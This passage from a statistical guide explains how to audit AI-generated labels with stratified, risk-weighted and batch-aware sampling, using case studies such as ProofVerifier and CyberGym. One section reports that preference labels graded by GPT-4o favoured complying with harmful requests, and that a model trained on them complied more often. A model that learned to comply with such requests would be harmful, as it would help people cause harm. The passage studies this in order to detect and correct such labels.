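Three hits in one subject are strong evidence because scattered errors rarely coincide. Suppose the data has 50 subjects of equal size. Whichever subject the first false label belongs to, the second has a 1 in 50 chance of landing there too, and so does the third:

(1/50) × (1/50) = 1/2,500

In case B, all three errors always share a subject, so this result is 2,500 times as likely in case B as in case A. An auditor who had given case B one chance in a hundred should now favour it by about 25 to 1. Finding only two errors that share a subject is much weaker evidence, because at least two of three scattered errors share a subject about 6% of the time.

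Scattered errors are more likely to fall in the same subject when subjects differ in size. If one subject makes up 30% of the data, three scattered errors all land in it 2.7% of the time. The odds also depend on whether the auditor stops at the third false label. A full sample of 628 labels from case A contains about six false ones, and the chance that at least three of them fall in the same subject is 1.5%.

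All of this assumes that the dataset records each label's subject. If it records only the prompt template and the date, the false labels in case B will be spread across templates and dates like any others. An auditor who reads them might still notice that they all concern public offices. But people who look for something in common among three examples usually find it. If each label has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each of which applies to a fifth of the labels, three labels chosen at random will share at least one feature 55% of the time.

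### Patterns that appear by chance

Instead of sampling the whole set, an auditor might check six labels in each of the 50 subjects. In case A, at least one of the 300 labels will be false 95% of the time, so some subject will almost always show one false label in six. That looks like an error rate of 17%, but the 95% interval around it runs from 0.4% to 64%. Two false labels in six are rarer. The chance is 0.146% for any one subject, but there are 50 subjects, and the chance that at least one of them shows two or more is

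1 − (1 − 0.00146)^50 = 7%

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A result that would be surprising in a subject chosen beforehand is much less surprising in the worst-looking of fifty. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk at 5% across fifty subjects, the auditor flags a subject only if scattered errors would produce its result less than 0.1% of the time. Two false labels in six checks just miss that limit, while three, with a probability of 0.002%, easily meet it. The stricter rule makes the auditor more likely to miss the pattern in case B, where six checks in the affected subject find at least two false labels 89% of the time but at least three only 66% of the time.

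The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the average share of false alarms among the patterns an auditor reports, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm at all. For each of L subjects, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least that bad if the errors were scattered, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest rank r at which

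p-value ≤ q × r / L

and reports the subjects up to that rank. Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 50 subjects and a q of 10%, the limit for the first subject is 0.2%, so two false labels in six are enough. Under either method, the number of comparisons has to include every feature the auditor looked at, including the ones that showed nothing.

A fresh sample gives a clearer answer. The auditor writes down the suspected group, then draws 20 new labels from it and counts the pattern as confirmed if at least three are false. If errors are scattered at a rate of 1%, this happens in 0.1% of tests, compared with 99.98% in case B. The auditor is testing only one group, so the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons. At one minute a check, the test takes 20 minutes. It is much less likely to detect a milder pattern. If 10% of the group's labels are false, 20 checks will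 find three or more false labels only 32% of the time.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how far a pattern can shrink on fresh examples. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer questions about documents from the LongBench v2 benchmark and looked for features of the examples that correlated with its errors. Of 34 features, 20 showed a difference in error rates of at least 10 points, but only one of these passed an ordinary significance test. That feature was a high density of entity phrases, such as names, and examples with it had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest (p = 0.008). After the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment for 34 comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.28, and on examples held back for confirmation, the difference shrank to 5 points.

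They also measured false alarms by shuffling the errors among the examples 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was due to chance. On three sets of questions, Benjamini-Hochberg with a q of 10% flagged something in 5% to 7% of the shuffles. Requiring a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the held-back examples reduced this to about 1.5%.

Failing to confirm a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits the size of their own, 115 to 160 examples, and planted a feature that made errors more likely. Their screening method, followed by the check on held-back examples, confirmed a 15-point difference in error rate less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points before they could confirm it 80% of the time. Case B has a 50-point difference, but the affected subject makes up only 2% of the data, whereas the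 planted feature applied to half of all examples.

### When labels come in batches

It is often convenient to check labels in batches, since an auditor can read one document and then check 20 labels about it. But labels from the same batch tend to be right or wrong together, so each additional one adds less information. The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965, measures the loss. Count each label as 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. Let v be the variance of that number, and r the correlation between two labels in the same batch. The number of false labels in a batch of m then has a variance of

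m × v + m(m−1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m−1)r)

Independent labels would have a variance of m × v. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation increases it:

design effect = 1 + (m−1)r

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. For 600 labels in 30 batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 labels carry as much information as 125 independent ones. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, here a factor of 2.2. If batches differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average size as an approximation. At a correlation of 1, each batch counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, so the effective sample size here would be 30.

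Kaur calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic, and the earlier example of 15 files, each with 20 labels about one subject, shows why. In case B the correlation within files is about 0.49, so the design effect is 10.4 and the 300 checks are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. A random sample of 29 labels has a 25% chance of including a false one, close to the exact figure of 26%. But the heuristic gives only a 0.3% chance of finding at least three false labels. The true chance is still about 26%, because any file from the affected subject contains about ten. Kaur's alternative is the beta-binomial model, in which each batch has its own error rate.

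Three false labels from separate files are better evidence of a problem with the whole subject than three from one file, which might all come from a single garbled document.

The same formula applies when several AI judges vote on one label, because the votes form a batch. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that rated the same items ten times. The correlations between a model's ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

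Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the preferences of AI judges with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. These three had an error correlation of 0.56, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The estimates of 3.5 and 1.4 describe how precisely the votes measure an average, and don't predict how often the majority will be right.

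### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

If no recorded feature matches the pattern, software can help find one. *Domino* (2022) defines the target as a group of examples that an expert in the field would recognise as coherent, and on which a model does worse than on other examples by more than a chosen margin. Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery. A typical algorithm converts each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar numbers, and then clusters the examples based on both these numbers and the model's errors. A person then describes what the members of each cluster share.

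Those descriptions are often wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an image model did badly, and asked them to describe where the model failed. Of the 136 descriptions they could test on new photographs, 51% were correct, meaning that the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on photographs that matched the description.

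| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another algorithm | 49% |
| Errors picked at random | 35% |

How well a description fitted the photographs in a cluster did not predict whether it was correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms select errors, so a cluster may show the broccoli the model missed and leave out similar broccoli it recognised. Three students who saw the same cluster gave the same description only a quarter of the time. The algorithms are several years old, but testing the description on a fresh sample is still the remedy, as it is for any other suspected pattern.

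These algorithms also need known errors, and an audit of 628 labels finds only about six. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make better use of limited human effort. A classifier picks the examples it is least sure about, a person says whether they belong to the group, and the classifier learns from the answers. On a group of online comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after a person had annotated 250 of 12,504 examples. A simpler classifier barely improved on the same group with fewer than 1,000 annotations.

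Other methods can scan every label without knowing which ones are false. Influence functions estimate how a trained model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. If the error would rise, the label is suspect. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15,000 preference labels, after reversing 6.6% of them to favour longer answers. The trusted set contained pairs in which the better answer was also concise. The method gave a reversed label a more suspicious score than an unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the labels were instead reversed to favour answers that flattered or agreed with the user, the figure was 71%.

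Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original human labels. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. A trusted set of 50 examples was enough, but it had to resemble the training data and target a particular bias. Influence functions are therefore better for checking a suspected pattern than for finding one nobody has thought of.

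Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an unsuspected pattern in AI-generated labels. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, had trained it on 378,341 preference pairs graded by GPT-4o. Xiao and Aranguri collected prompts that the model answered differently before and after this training. For each prompt, they measured the difference between the two answers in the model's internal activations. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, then clustered the prompts and pairs by how similar these differences were. In one cluster, the labels ranked answers that complied with harmful requests above answers that refused.

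The trained model showed a matching behavior. It complied with 7.6% of harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, while the earlier version almost never did. To test whether the labels caused this, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by how closely they matched the behavior, altered the top 30,000, and trained the model again.

| Change to the training data | Harmful requests the new model complied with |
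|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.7% |
| Top 30,000 by a gradient-based influence method removed | 5.8% |
| Top 30,000 by an AI judge's toxicity ratings removed | 3.6% |
| Top 30,000 by activations removed | 2.9% |
| Top 30,000 by activations reversed | 1.7% |

When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the influence method and the AI judge did better than the activations. The largest reduction came from filtering by which model had written each answer, which the dataset already recorded. Four models had written an unusually large share of the preferred answers near the top of a related ranking, and removing all their pairs brought compliance down to 1.2%. The method requires a successor model that has already trained on the labels, and a person still has to work out what each cluster means. It also gives no error rate. The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, and only a random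 sample from them could show how many had false labels.

### The ProofVerifier audit

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined AI votes with human checks by group. The goal was to train models to judge written mathematical proofs, which required many proofs labeled as correct or incorrect. The problems came from the Putnam competition, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and a collection called OlympiadBench. Four AI models wrote proofs in several ways, such as starting from scratch, rephrasing a reference solution, or filling in steps that the researchers had removed from one.

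DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it once each. Yang and colleagues kept a label only if all five judgments agreed. They then grouped the proofs by source, method and the model that wrote them, because they expected proofs produced in the same way to lead to similar labeling errors.

For each group, the researchers first generated proofs for a 5% sample of the problems. People checked some of these proofs in three cumulative rounds, which covered about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the planned group. The AI labels had to match the human verdicts at least 75% of the time after the first round, 80% after the second and 90% after the third. If a group failed any round, the researchers discarded all of it. They also required at least 30 checked proofs per group. With 27 matches in 30, the Clopper-Pearson method gives 90% confidence that the group's true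 agreement rate is above 79.1%.

Human auditors checked 30 groups and accepted 18. In the accepted groups, the AI labels matched the human verdicts 94.3% of the time on average. The work took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated at least 1,200 hours to check every proof. The resulting training set has 20,904 examples, including some with human-written proofs. Training on it raised the largest model's accuracy on 238 human-labeled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%.

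The audit shows that unanimity was not enough. In the 12 rejected groups, all five AI judgments agreed on every label that counted, yet those labels matched the human verdicts only 50% to 87% of the time. The errors often ran in one direction:

| Group | "Correct" labels that people confirmed | "Incorrect" labels that people confirmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Olympiad, rephrased by GPT-5-mini | 14 of 14 | 4 of 13 | Rejected |
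| OlympiadBench, steps filled in by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 14 | Rejected |
| Putnam, written by Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13 of 19 | 2 of 5 | Rejected |
| Putnam, written by DeepSeek-R1 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 | Accepted |
| OlympiadBench, rephrased by GPT-5-mini | 21 of 21 | 0 of 1 | Accepted |

In the first group, the judges unanimously rejected nine proofs that people considered valid. Training on those labels would have taught a successor model to reject good proofs of that kind. Dividing the audit into groups exposed the problem.

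A unanimity rule leaves such errors behind because all the judges make them together. Suppose all five judgments are wrong on 2% of proofs because of a shared misconception, and each is independently wrong on 10% of the rest. A single judgment is then wrong about 12% of the time, mostly through random error. The rule removes practically all the random errors, because independent errors almost never produce five matching wrong verdicts. But it also discards 41% of the proofs unaffected by the misconception, because at least one judge gets them wrong, and it keeps every affected proof. The error rate among the remaining labels falls by more than two thirds, to 3.3%, and nearly all of those errors come from the misconception.

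The five judgments were also far from independent. Three came from the same model, and if its repeated ratings are as correlated as those of other models, those three votes count as only 1.05 to 1.5 independent ones. The three judging models had also written many of the proofs. Choosing models from different companies may not make the judgments much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Among frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40).

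The human checks are a better safeguard, but there were few of them. Five of the 18 accepted groups had fewer than the required 30 checked proofs. The agreement figures also leave out proofs on which the AI judges disagreed, so each is based on only 15 to 28 labels. The smallest of these groups had 14 matches in 15, which puts the lower limit for its agreement rate at about 76%. Because the researchers sampled whole problems, several proofs could concern the same problem, which would reduce the effective sample size further. If each problem supplied three of a group's 30 proofs, and the correlation between proofs of the same problem was 0.2, the 30 proofs would provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

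With 20 labels, a group whose true agreement is 85% has a 40% chance of reaching the final threshold of 90%, so some accepted groups were probably worse than they looked. The average of 94.3% is probably too high as well, because it comes from the same checks that decided which groups to accept. Any pattern measured on the data used to select it has this problem. A few fresh checks in each accepted group would give a less biased average.

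An overall threshold can also miss errors in the less common verdict. Yang and colleagues accepted the proofs that GPT-5-mini had rephrased from OlympiadBench because 21 of 22 labels matched. The one mismatch was the only "incorrect" label in the sample, and the training set contains 75 "incorrect" labels from that group. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that annotation errors can bias later results even when accuracy and agreement are high.

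Even with perfect measurement, a group can meet a 90% threshold when the judges consistently mislabel one proof in ten. Suppose the judges always reject valid proofs that use a certain technique, and a tenth of a group's proofs are of this kind. The group's true agreement is 90%, and with 20 labels it will reach the threshold about two times in three. If it passes, the auditors will have seen at most two of the false labels. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three, they would need to compare 61 labels in that group, nearly three times the average number compared in the groups that passed.

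## When do stratified and risk-weighted samples find more?

A stratified sample finds more false labels than a simple random one when the errors are concentrated in a small group that is recorded in the dataset. A risk-weighted sample finds more when labels with higher risk scores are more likely to be false. When these conditions don't hold, either method can do worse than a simple random sample of the same size.

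### Spreading the checks across groups

Suppose an auditor again divides 300 checks equally among 50 subjects, choosing six labels at random from each. This is a simple stratified sample. If half the labels in one subject are false, the chance that the six checks there include at least one false label is

1 − 0.5^6 = 98%

The size of the subject does not appear in this formula, but it matters a lot in a simple random sample, where each subject receives checks roughly in proportion to its size. A subject that makes up 2% of the data gets six of the 300 checks on average, so the random sample does almost as well as the stratified one, falling slightly short only because the number of checks varies from sample to sample. A subject that makes up 0.2% of the data gets 0.6 checks on average, and more than half of all random samples contain none of its labels.

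| Affected subject's share of the data | Share of its labels that are false | Chance of finding one with 300 random checks | Chance with six checks per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (case B) | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 26% | 98% |
| 50% | 2% | 95% | 11% |

The gap is even wider if an auditor needs to find two false labels in the same subject, the minimum evidence of a pattern. For the subject with 0.2% of the data, six checks per subject find at least two false labels 89% of the time, while 300 random checks do so less than 4% of the time.

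Stratifying can find fewer false labels than random sampling, as the last row of the table shows. One subject makes up half the data, and 2% of its labels are false. A random sample would include about 150 labels from that subject, but a sample with equal numbers per subject would include only six, and all six would probably be correct.

Stratifying also doesn't help if the groups are unrelated to the errors. If the dataset in case B recorded 50 equally common prompt templates instead of subjects, six checks per template would find a false label 95% of the time, the same as 300 random checks.

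Every dataset has at least one useful feature to stratify by, which is the label itself. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows why this can be worthwhile. In its example, 13% of postings have the feature that the labels are meant to mark, and the labeling model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 missed cases, spread over ten groups. In the paper's application, missed cases rather than false positives caused all of the bias in the final result. It therefore recommends checking both positive and negative labels in every group, with extra checks on negative labels where missed cases are most likely.

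### Estimating the average

When some groups get more than their share of checks, the raw share of false labels in the sample no longer estimates the overall error rate. Suppose the auditor finds three false labels among the six checks in the subject with 0.2% of the data, and none among the other 294. The raw share is 3 in 300, or 1%. The stratified estimator corrects this by weighting each group's result by the group's size:

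estimated error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W_L p_L

Here L is the number of groups, W_g is group g's share of all labels, and p_g is the share of false labels among the labels checked in that group. In the example, the estimate is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.1%, a tenth of the raw figure.

How precise the estimate is depends on how the auditor divides the checks. If n_g is the number of checks in group g, and the auditor checks only a small part of each group, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all groups of

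W_g² × S_g² / n_g

where S_g² is the group's true error rate multiplied by one minus that rate. The three standard ways to divide n checks are:

| Allocation | Checks in group g | What the auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | n / L | The number of groups |
| Proportional | n × W_g | The size of each group |
| Neyman | n × W_g S_g / (sum of W S over all groups) | The size and error rate of each group |

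Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of checks. Removing one check from a group raises the variance by about W_g² S_g² / n_g². If this increase were larger in one group than in another, the auditor could lower the variance by moving a check from the second group to the first. The best allocation therefore makes the increase equal in all groups, so n_g is proportional to W_g S_g. An auditor who knows nothing about the error rates can treat S_g as equal in all groups, which gives proportional allocation.

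If case B also had scattered errors at a rate of 0.5% in all the other subjects, a simple random sample of 300 checks would estimate the overall error rate with a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Proportional allocation would reduce this to 0.57 points. Neyman allocation would raise the number of checks in the affected subject from 6 to 38 and reduce the standard error to 0.46 points. A simple random sample would need about 700 checks to do as well.

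Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the allocations on groups of very different sizes. They used GPT-5.5's stated confidence to group its answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. For each allocation, they simulated 5,000 audits of 200 checks each and measured the estimate's typical error (the square root of the average squared error). The last column below gives the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

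| Allocation | Typical error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 points | about 75 |
| Proportional | 2.46 points | about 250 |
| Neyman, using the true error rates | 2.41 points | about 260 |

With equal allocation, 200 checks were only as effective as 75. The model's confidence levels were bunched together, so a few groups contained most of the answers, but equal allocation assigned many of the checks to nearly empty groups.

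The best allocation depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate the overall average or find a small bad subject. A subject with 0.2% of the data barely affects the average. Even if the auditor's figure for that subject is wrong by 50 points, the overall estimate moves by only 0.1 points, so six checks there are mostly wasted. But an auditor looking for a bad subject needs those checks, and proportional allocation would give that subject less than one. This is why equal numbers per subject were much better at finding a small bad subject in the earlier result.

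An auditor with a larger budget can combine equal and proportional allocation. With 600 checks, the auditor could put six in each of the 50 subjects and divide the other 300 in proportion to size. If half the labels in a subject were false, the chance of finding at least one of them would be at least 98%, however small the subject. The weighted estimate would be at least as precise as one from 300 proportional checks.

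Neyman allocation requires the auditor to know each group's error rate before the audit. Choi and colleagues estimate these rates from a pilot of ten checks per group, then use the estimates to divide the remaining checks. They add half an error to each group's pilot error count and one to the number checked, so that a group with ten clean checks gets a provisional error rate of 4.5% instead of zero and still receives more checks. The pilot becomes large if there are many groups, since 50 subjects would require 500 checks.

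Pooling the pilot with the later checks would also tend to make the estimated error rate too low. A group whose pilot happens to find many errors gets many more checks, which pull its estimated rate back towards the true one, but a group whose pilot happens to find none gets few, so its estimate stays too low. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot's errors as they are and using only the later checks to estimate the error rate among the labels outside the pilot.

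### The CyberGym label audit

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used an unequal allocation on AI-generated labels. CyberGym is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in software. Ding and Wu checked whether the materials for each of its 1,507 tasks all referred to the same flaw. A language model labeled every task twice with the same instructions, and experts reviewed all 107 tasks on which the two rounds disagreed. In four of those tasks, both labels were wrong.

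The labels matched across rounds on the other 1,400 tasks, but a model can make the same mistake twice. Ding and Wu therefore drew 90 of these tasks, taking a larger share of those with rarer labels, and had people review them without seeing the labels.

| Label | Tasks | Checked | False labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| The "fixed" program still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
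| Description and patch concern a different flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated patch | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Two false labels in 90 checks make a raw error rate of 2.2%. But both were in a group that supplied 28% of the checks and only 11% of the tasks. Weighting by group size gives

(149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%

or about 12 false labels among the 1,400.

Proportional allocation would have put about ten checks in that group instead of 25. If 12 of its 149 labels are false, ten checks would find at least one about 58% of the time, compared with about 90% for 25 checks. But the largest group got 40 checks instead of 73, so its result was weaker. By the rule of three, 40 checks that find no errors are consistent with an error rate of up to 7.5%, or 85 false labels in the largest group alone. Ding and Wu therefore do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

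### Weighting by risk

In risk-weighted sampling, labels that seem likelier to be false, or more harmful if false, have a higher chance of selection. The auditor has to know each label's chance in order to correct for it. If c_i is the chance that label i enters the sample, then

estimated number of false labels = sum of 1/c_i over the false labels found

The inverse-probability estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, counts each false label found in the sample as 1/c_i false labels, where c_i is that label's chance of selection. A false label with a 1 in 100 chance of selection therefore counts as 100. The estimate is right on average because each false label has a chance c_i of adding 1/c_i to the total, so it adds 1 on average. The stratified estimator is the special case in which all labels in a group have the same chance of selection.

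Suppose a risk score marks 50,000 of a million labels as high-risk. The auditor checks 500 of these and 500 of the other 950,000, and finds 25 false labels in the high-risk part and one elsewhere. The high-risk labels each had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and the others a 1 in 1,900 chance, so the estimate is

25 × 100 + 1 × 1,900 = 4,400 false labels

This is an error rate of 0.44%, while the raw share in the sample is 2.6%. The one false label outside the high-risk part accounts for 43% of the estimate. If the auditor had happened to miss it, the estimate would have been 0.25%.

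Accountants use a similar method called monetary-unit sampling. The auditor draws individual dollars at random from the accounts and examines the whole item each dollar belongs to. In HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, a $1,000 item is four times as likely to enter the sample as a $250 item. The weight represents how large the error could be. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an account's recorded value as the bound financial auditors use for its possible error.

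Monetary unit sampling can never select an item recorded at zero, even if its true value is large, because the item contains no recorded dollars. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* explains that auditors usually test zero and negative balances separately. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard for audit sampling, requires every item to have a chance of selection. It also warns that a result for one group applies only to that group. If an auditor examines the 20% of items that make up 90% of an account's value, the auditor needs separate evidence for the other 10% of the value unless it is too small to matter.

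Risk-weighted sampling needs far fewer checks when the risk score is good. If 0.1% of all labels are false, a random sample needs 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a score isolates a set of labels of which 5% are false, 59 checks in that set give the same chance. But if the score is uninformative, 0.1% of the labels in the set are false, as elsewhere, and 59 checks give only a 6% chance of finding one.

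Pinterest uses risk-weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a model's risk score. In three policy areas, adding the risk score made violations 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the sample as weighting by views alone. A different AI model judges the sampled items, but the sampling would work the same way with human auditors.

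Making the weights steeper does not always help. In a simulation with 10,000 checks, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did. Weights that steep give a low-scoring violation a tiny chance of selection, so each of the few sampled must represent a very large number of violations, and the estimate varies widely from sample to sample.

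For estimating an error rate, Neyman allocation makes a label's chance of selection proportional to √(e(1−e)), where e is the predicted chance that the label is false. A label with a 25% chance of being false should therefore be about four times as likely to enter the sample as one with a 1% chance. Selection in proportion to e would make it 25 times as likely.

Lin and colleagues weighted their checks in this way on the Kenyan species labels, which reduced the median number of checks from 814 with random sampling to 603. On CleanCoNLL, where few labels were false, the number fell only from 293 to 281.

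They also tested two methods from *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The first samples labels in proportion to their predicted chance of error. The second samples at random and uses the predictions only to adjust the estimate, learning to ignore them if they are uninformative. On the Kenyan labels, the first method usually failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks, while the second needed 2,016. On a set of image labels, sampling by predicted error needed fewer checks (1,671) than random sampling (2,631).

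### Confidence, disagreement and harm as risk scores

The easiest risk score to obtain is the labeling model's own confidence, though it tends to be too high. On a benchmark of questions with images, Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested were overconfident on average, one by nearly 60 points. Confidence can still be useful for grouping labels, because answers with higher confidence are generally more accurate. The stratified estimate doesn't require the confidence scores to be correct, since the auditor measures each group's error rate directly.

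Systematic errors are a harder problem, because a model's confidence can be just as high for them as for its correct answers. In case B, the labeling model's outdated training text contained nothing that would lower its confidence. Asking the model several times does not help if it gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and reports that they remain as common or become more common as models get larger, while other errors become much rarer. All four types of error detector it tested performed poorly on them.

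One of those detectors measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning across attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites results in which the detector scored an error as more suspicious than a correct answer 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied, but only 46% of the time when they were all the same. Guessing would score 50%. An auditor who used this detector to choose which labels to check would therefore be slightly less likely to find self-consistent errors than one who chose at random.

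Althoubi's own experiments suggest that reasoning makes errors harder to spot from disagreement between a model's attempts. He tested Qwen3 language models, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The model also made fewer errors when it reasoned.

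A higher confidence score can even mean that a label is more likely to be wrong. Althoubi found that a higher probability for the smaller model's own answer predicted a correct answer when the model answered without reasoning, but a wrong one when it reasoned first. Sampling low-confidence labels may therefore help an auditor find errors in one labeling run but miss them in the next, even if the model has not changed.

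Another possible risk score is disagreement between models. Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model can expose some that repeated attempts by the first would miss. To find wrong answers in the keys of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*) flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them, confirmed 238 (23.8%) as errors in the key and judged 653 (65.4%) to be false alarms.

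Nearly a quarter of the flagged answers were false, so disagreement was a good guide to where to look for errors. But as Berriche and colleagues make clear, the 23.8% does not measure the error rate among unflagged questions. Those might include errors that the models share with the key. In the ProofVerifier audit, people rejected many labels on which all the AI judgments had agreed.

An auditor can catch shared errors only by checking some labels on which the models agree. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) did this in an audit of labels that identified the speaker as a teacher or a student. The researchers divided the recordings into six groups so that the audit could correct labels where the model and the transcript agreed as well as where they differed. Correcting the labels raised the model's score for recognising the teacher from 0.84 to 0.94 on a scale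 from 0 to 1, so most of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. A single annotator made the corrections.

A harm score ranks labels by how much damage they would do if they were false, regardless of how likely that is. For example, payments to landowners could depend on a biodiversity score calculated from the Kenyan species labels. Lin and colleagues point out that mistaking a cow for a lion would add a rare species and could inflate the payment, while confusing two common, closely related species might hardly matter. The experts' corrections reduced the biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. Across five scores of this kind, Lin and colleagues needed 6% to 38% fewer checks when they chose them by their likely effect on the score than when they considered only uncertainty about the labels.

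A pure harm score does not depend on the labeling model's confidence, so it can help the auditor find errors that the model made confidently. However, someone must decide in advance which errors would be harmful. In case B, a confidence score would give the false labels about public offices a low chance of selection, and so would a disagreement score if the other models' training text was equally out of date. A harm score would raise that chance only if someone had already judged public offices important.

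### Giving every label a chance of selection

If every false label has a low risk score, an auditor who checks only high-risk labels will find none of them. The auditor can guard against this by drawing part of the sample at random from the whole dataset. With 150 random checks and 150 high-risk ones, the random half would find a false label in case B 78% of the time, compared with 95% for 300 random checks and zero for 300 high-risk ones. If the score were good and 5% of the high-risk labels were false, the 150 high-risk checks would almost certainly find one.

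A tiny chance of selection is not enough for a reliable estimate. Suppose each of the 10,000 false labels in case B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering the sample. About 90% of audits would then find none of them and estimate an error rate of zero. In most of the rest, the auditor would find one false label, count it as 100,000 false labels, and estimate an error rate of 10%. The estimates would average the correct 1% over many audits, but hardly any single audit would come close to it.

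Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrated the same problem with survey data. They wanted to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate by questioning only some of the people in a survey, chosen according to how uncertain a model was about each person's answer. They had trained the model on very little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and the weighted sample gave a less precise estimate than a uniform one. Their remedy is to mix the two:

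chance of selection = (1 − ρ) × risk-weighted chance + ρ × uniform chance

They choose the value of ρ, between 0 and 1, that should give the lowest variance after allowing for mistakes in the predicted errors. On the survey data, the mixture was more precise than either method alone. It also limits how much any one label can distort the estimate. If ρ is one half, every label keeps at least half the chance of selection it would have in a uniform sample, so no false label can count for more than twice what it would there. Lin and colleagues build a similar mixture into their weights.

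*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* used a simpler combination of a random sample and every doubtful case. The researchers studied how developers change skills, which are packages of instructions for AI agents. An AI agent labeled the changes in 1,220 records, often with several labels per record, and rated its confidence in each label. Auditors then checked 293 random records and all 35 records with at least one low-confidence label. Ten records were in both sets, so the total was 318.

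| Records checked | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 293 random records | 30 | 136 |
| 25 other records with low-confidence labels | 25 | 2 |

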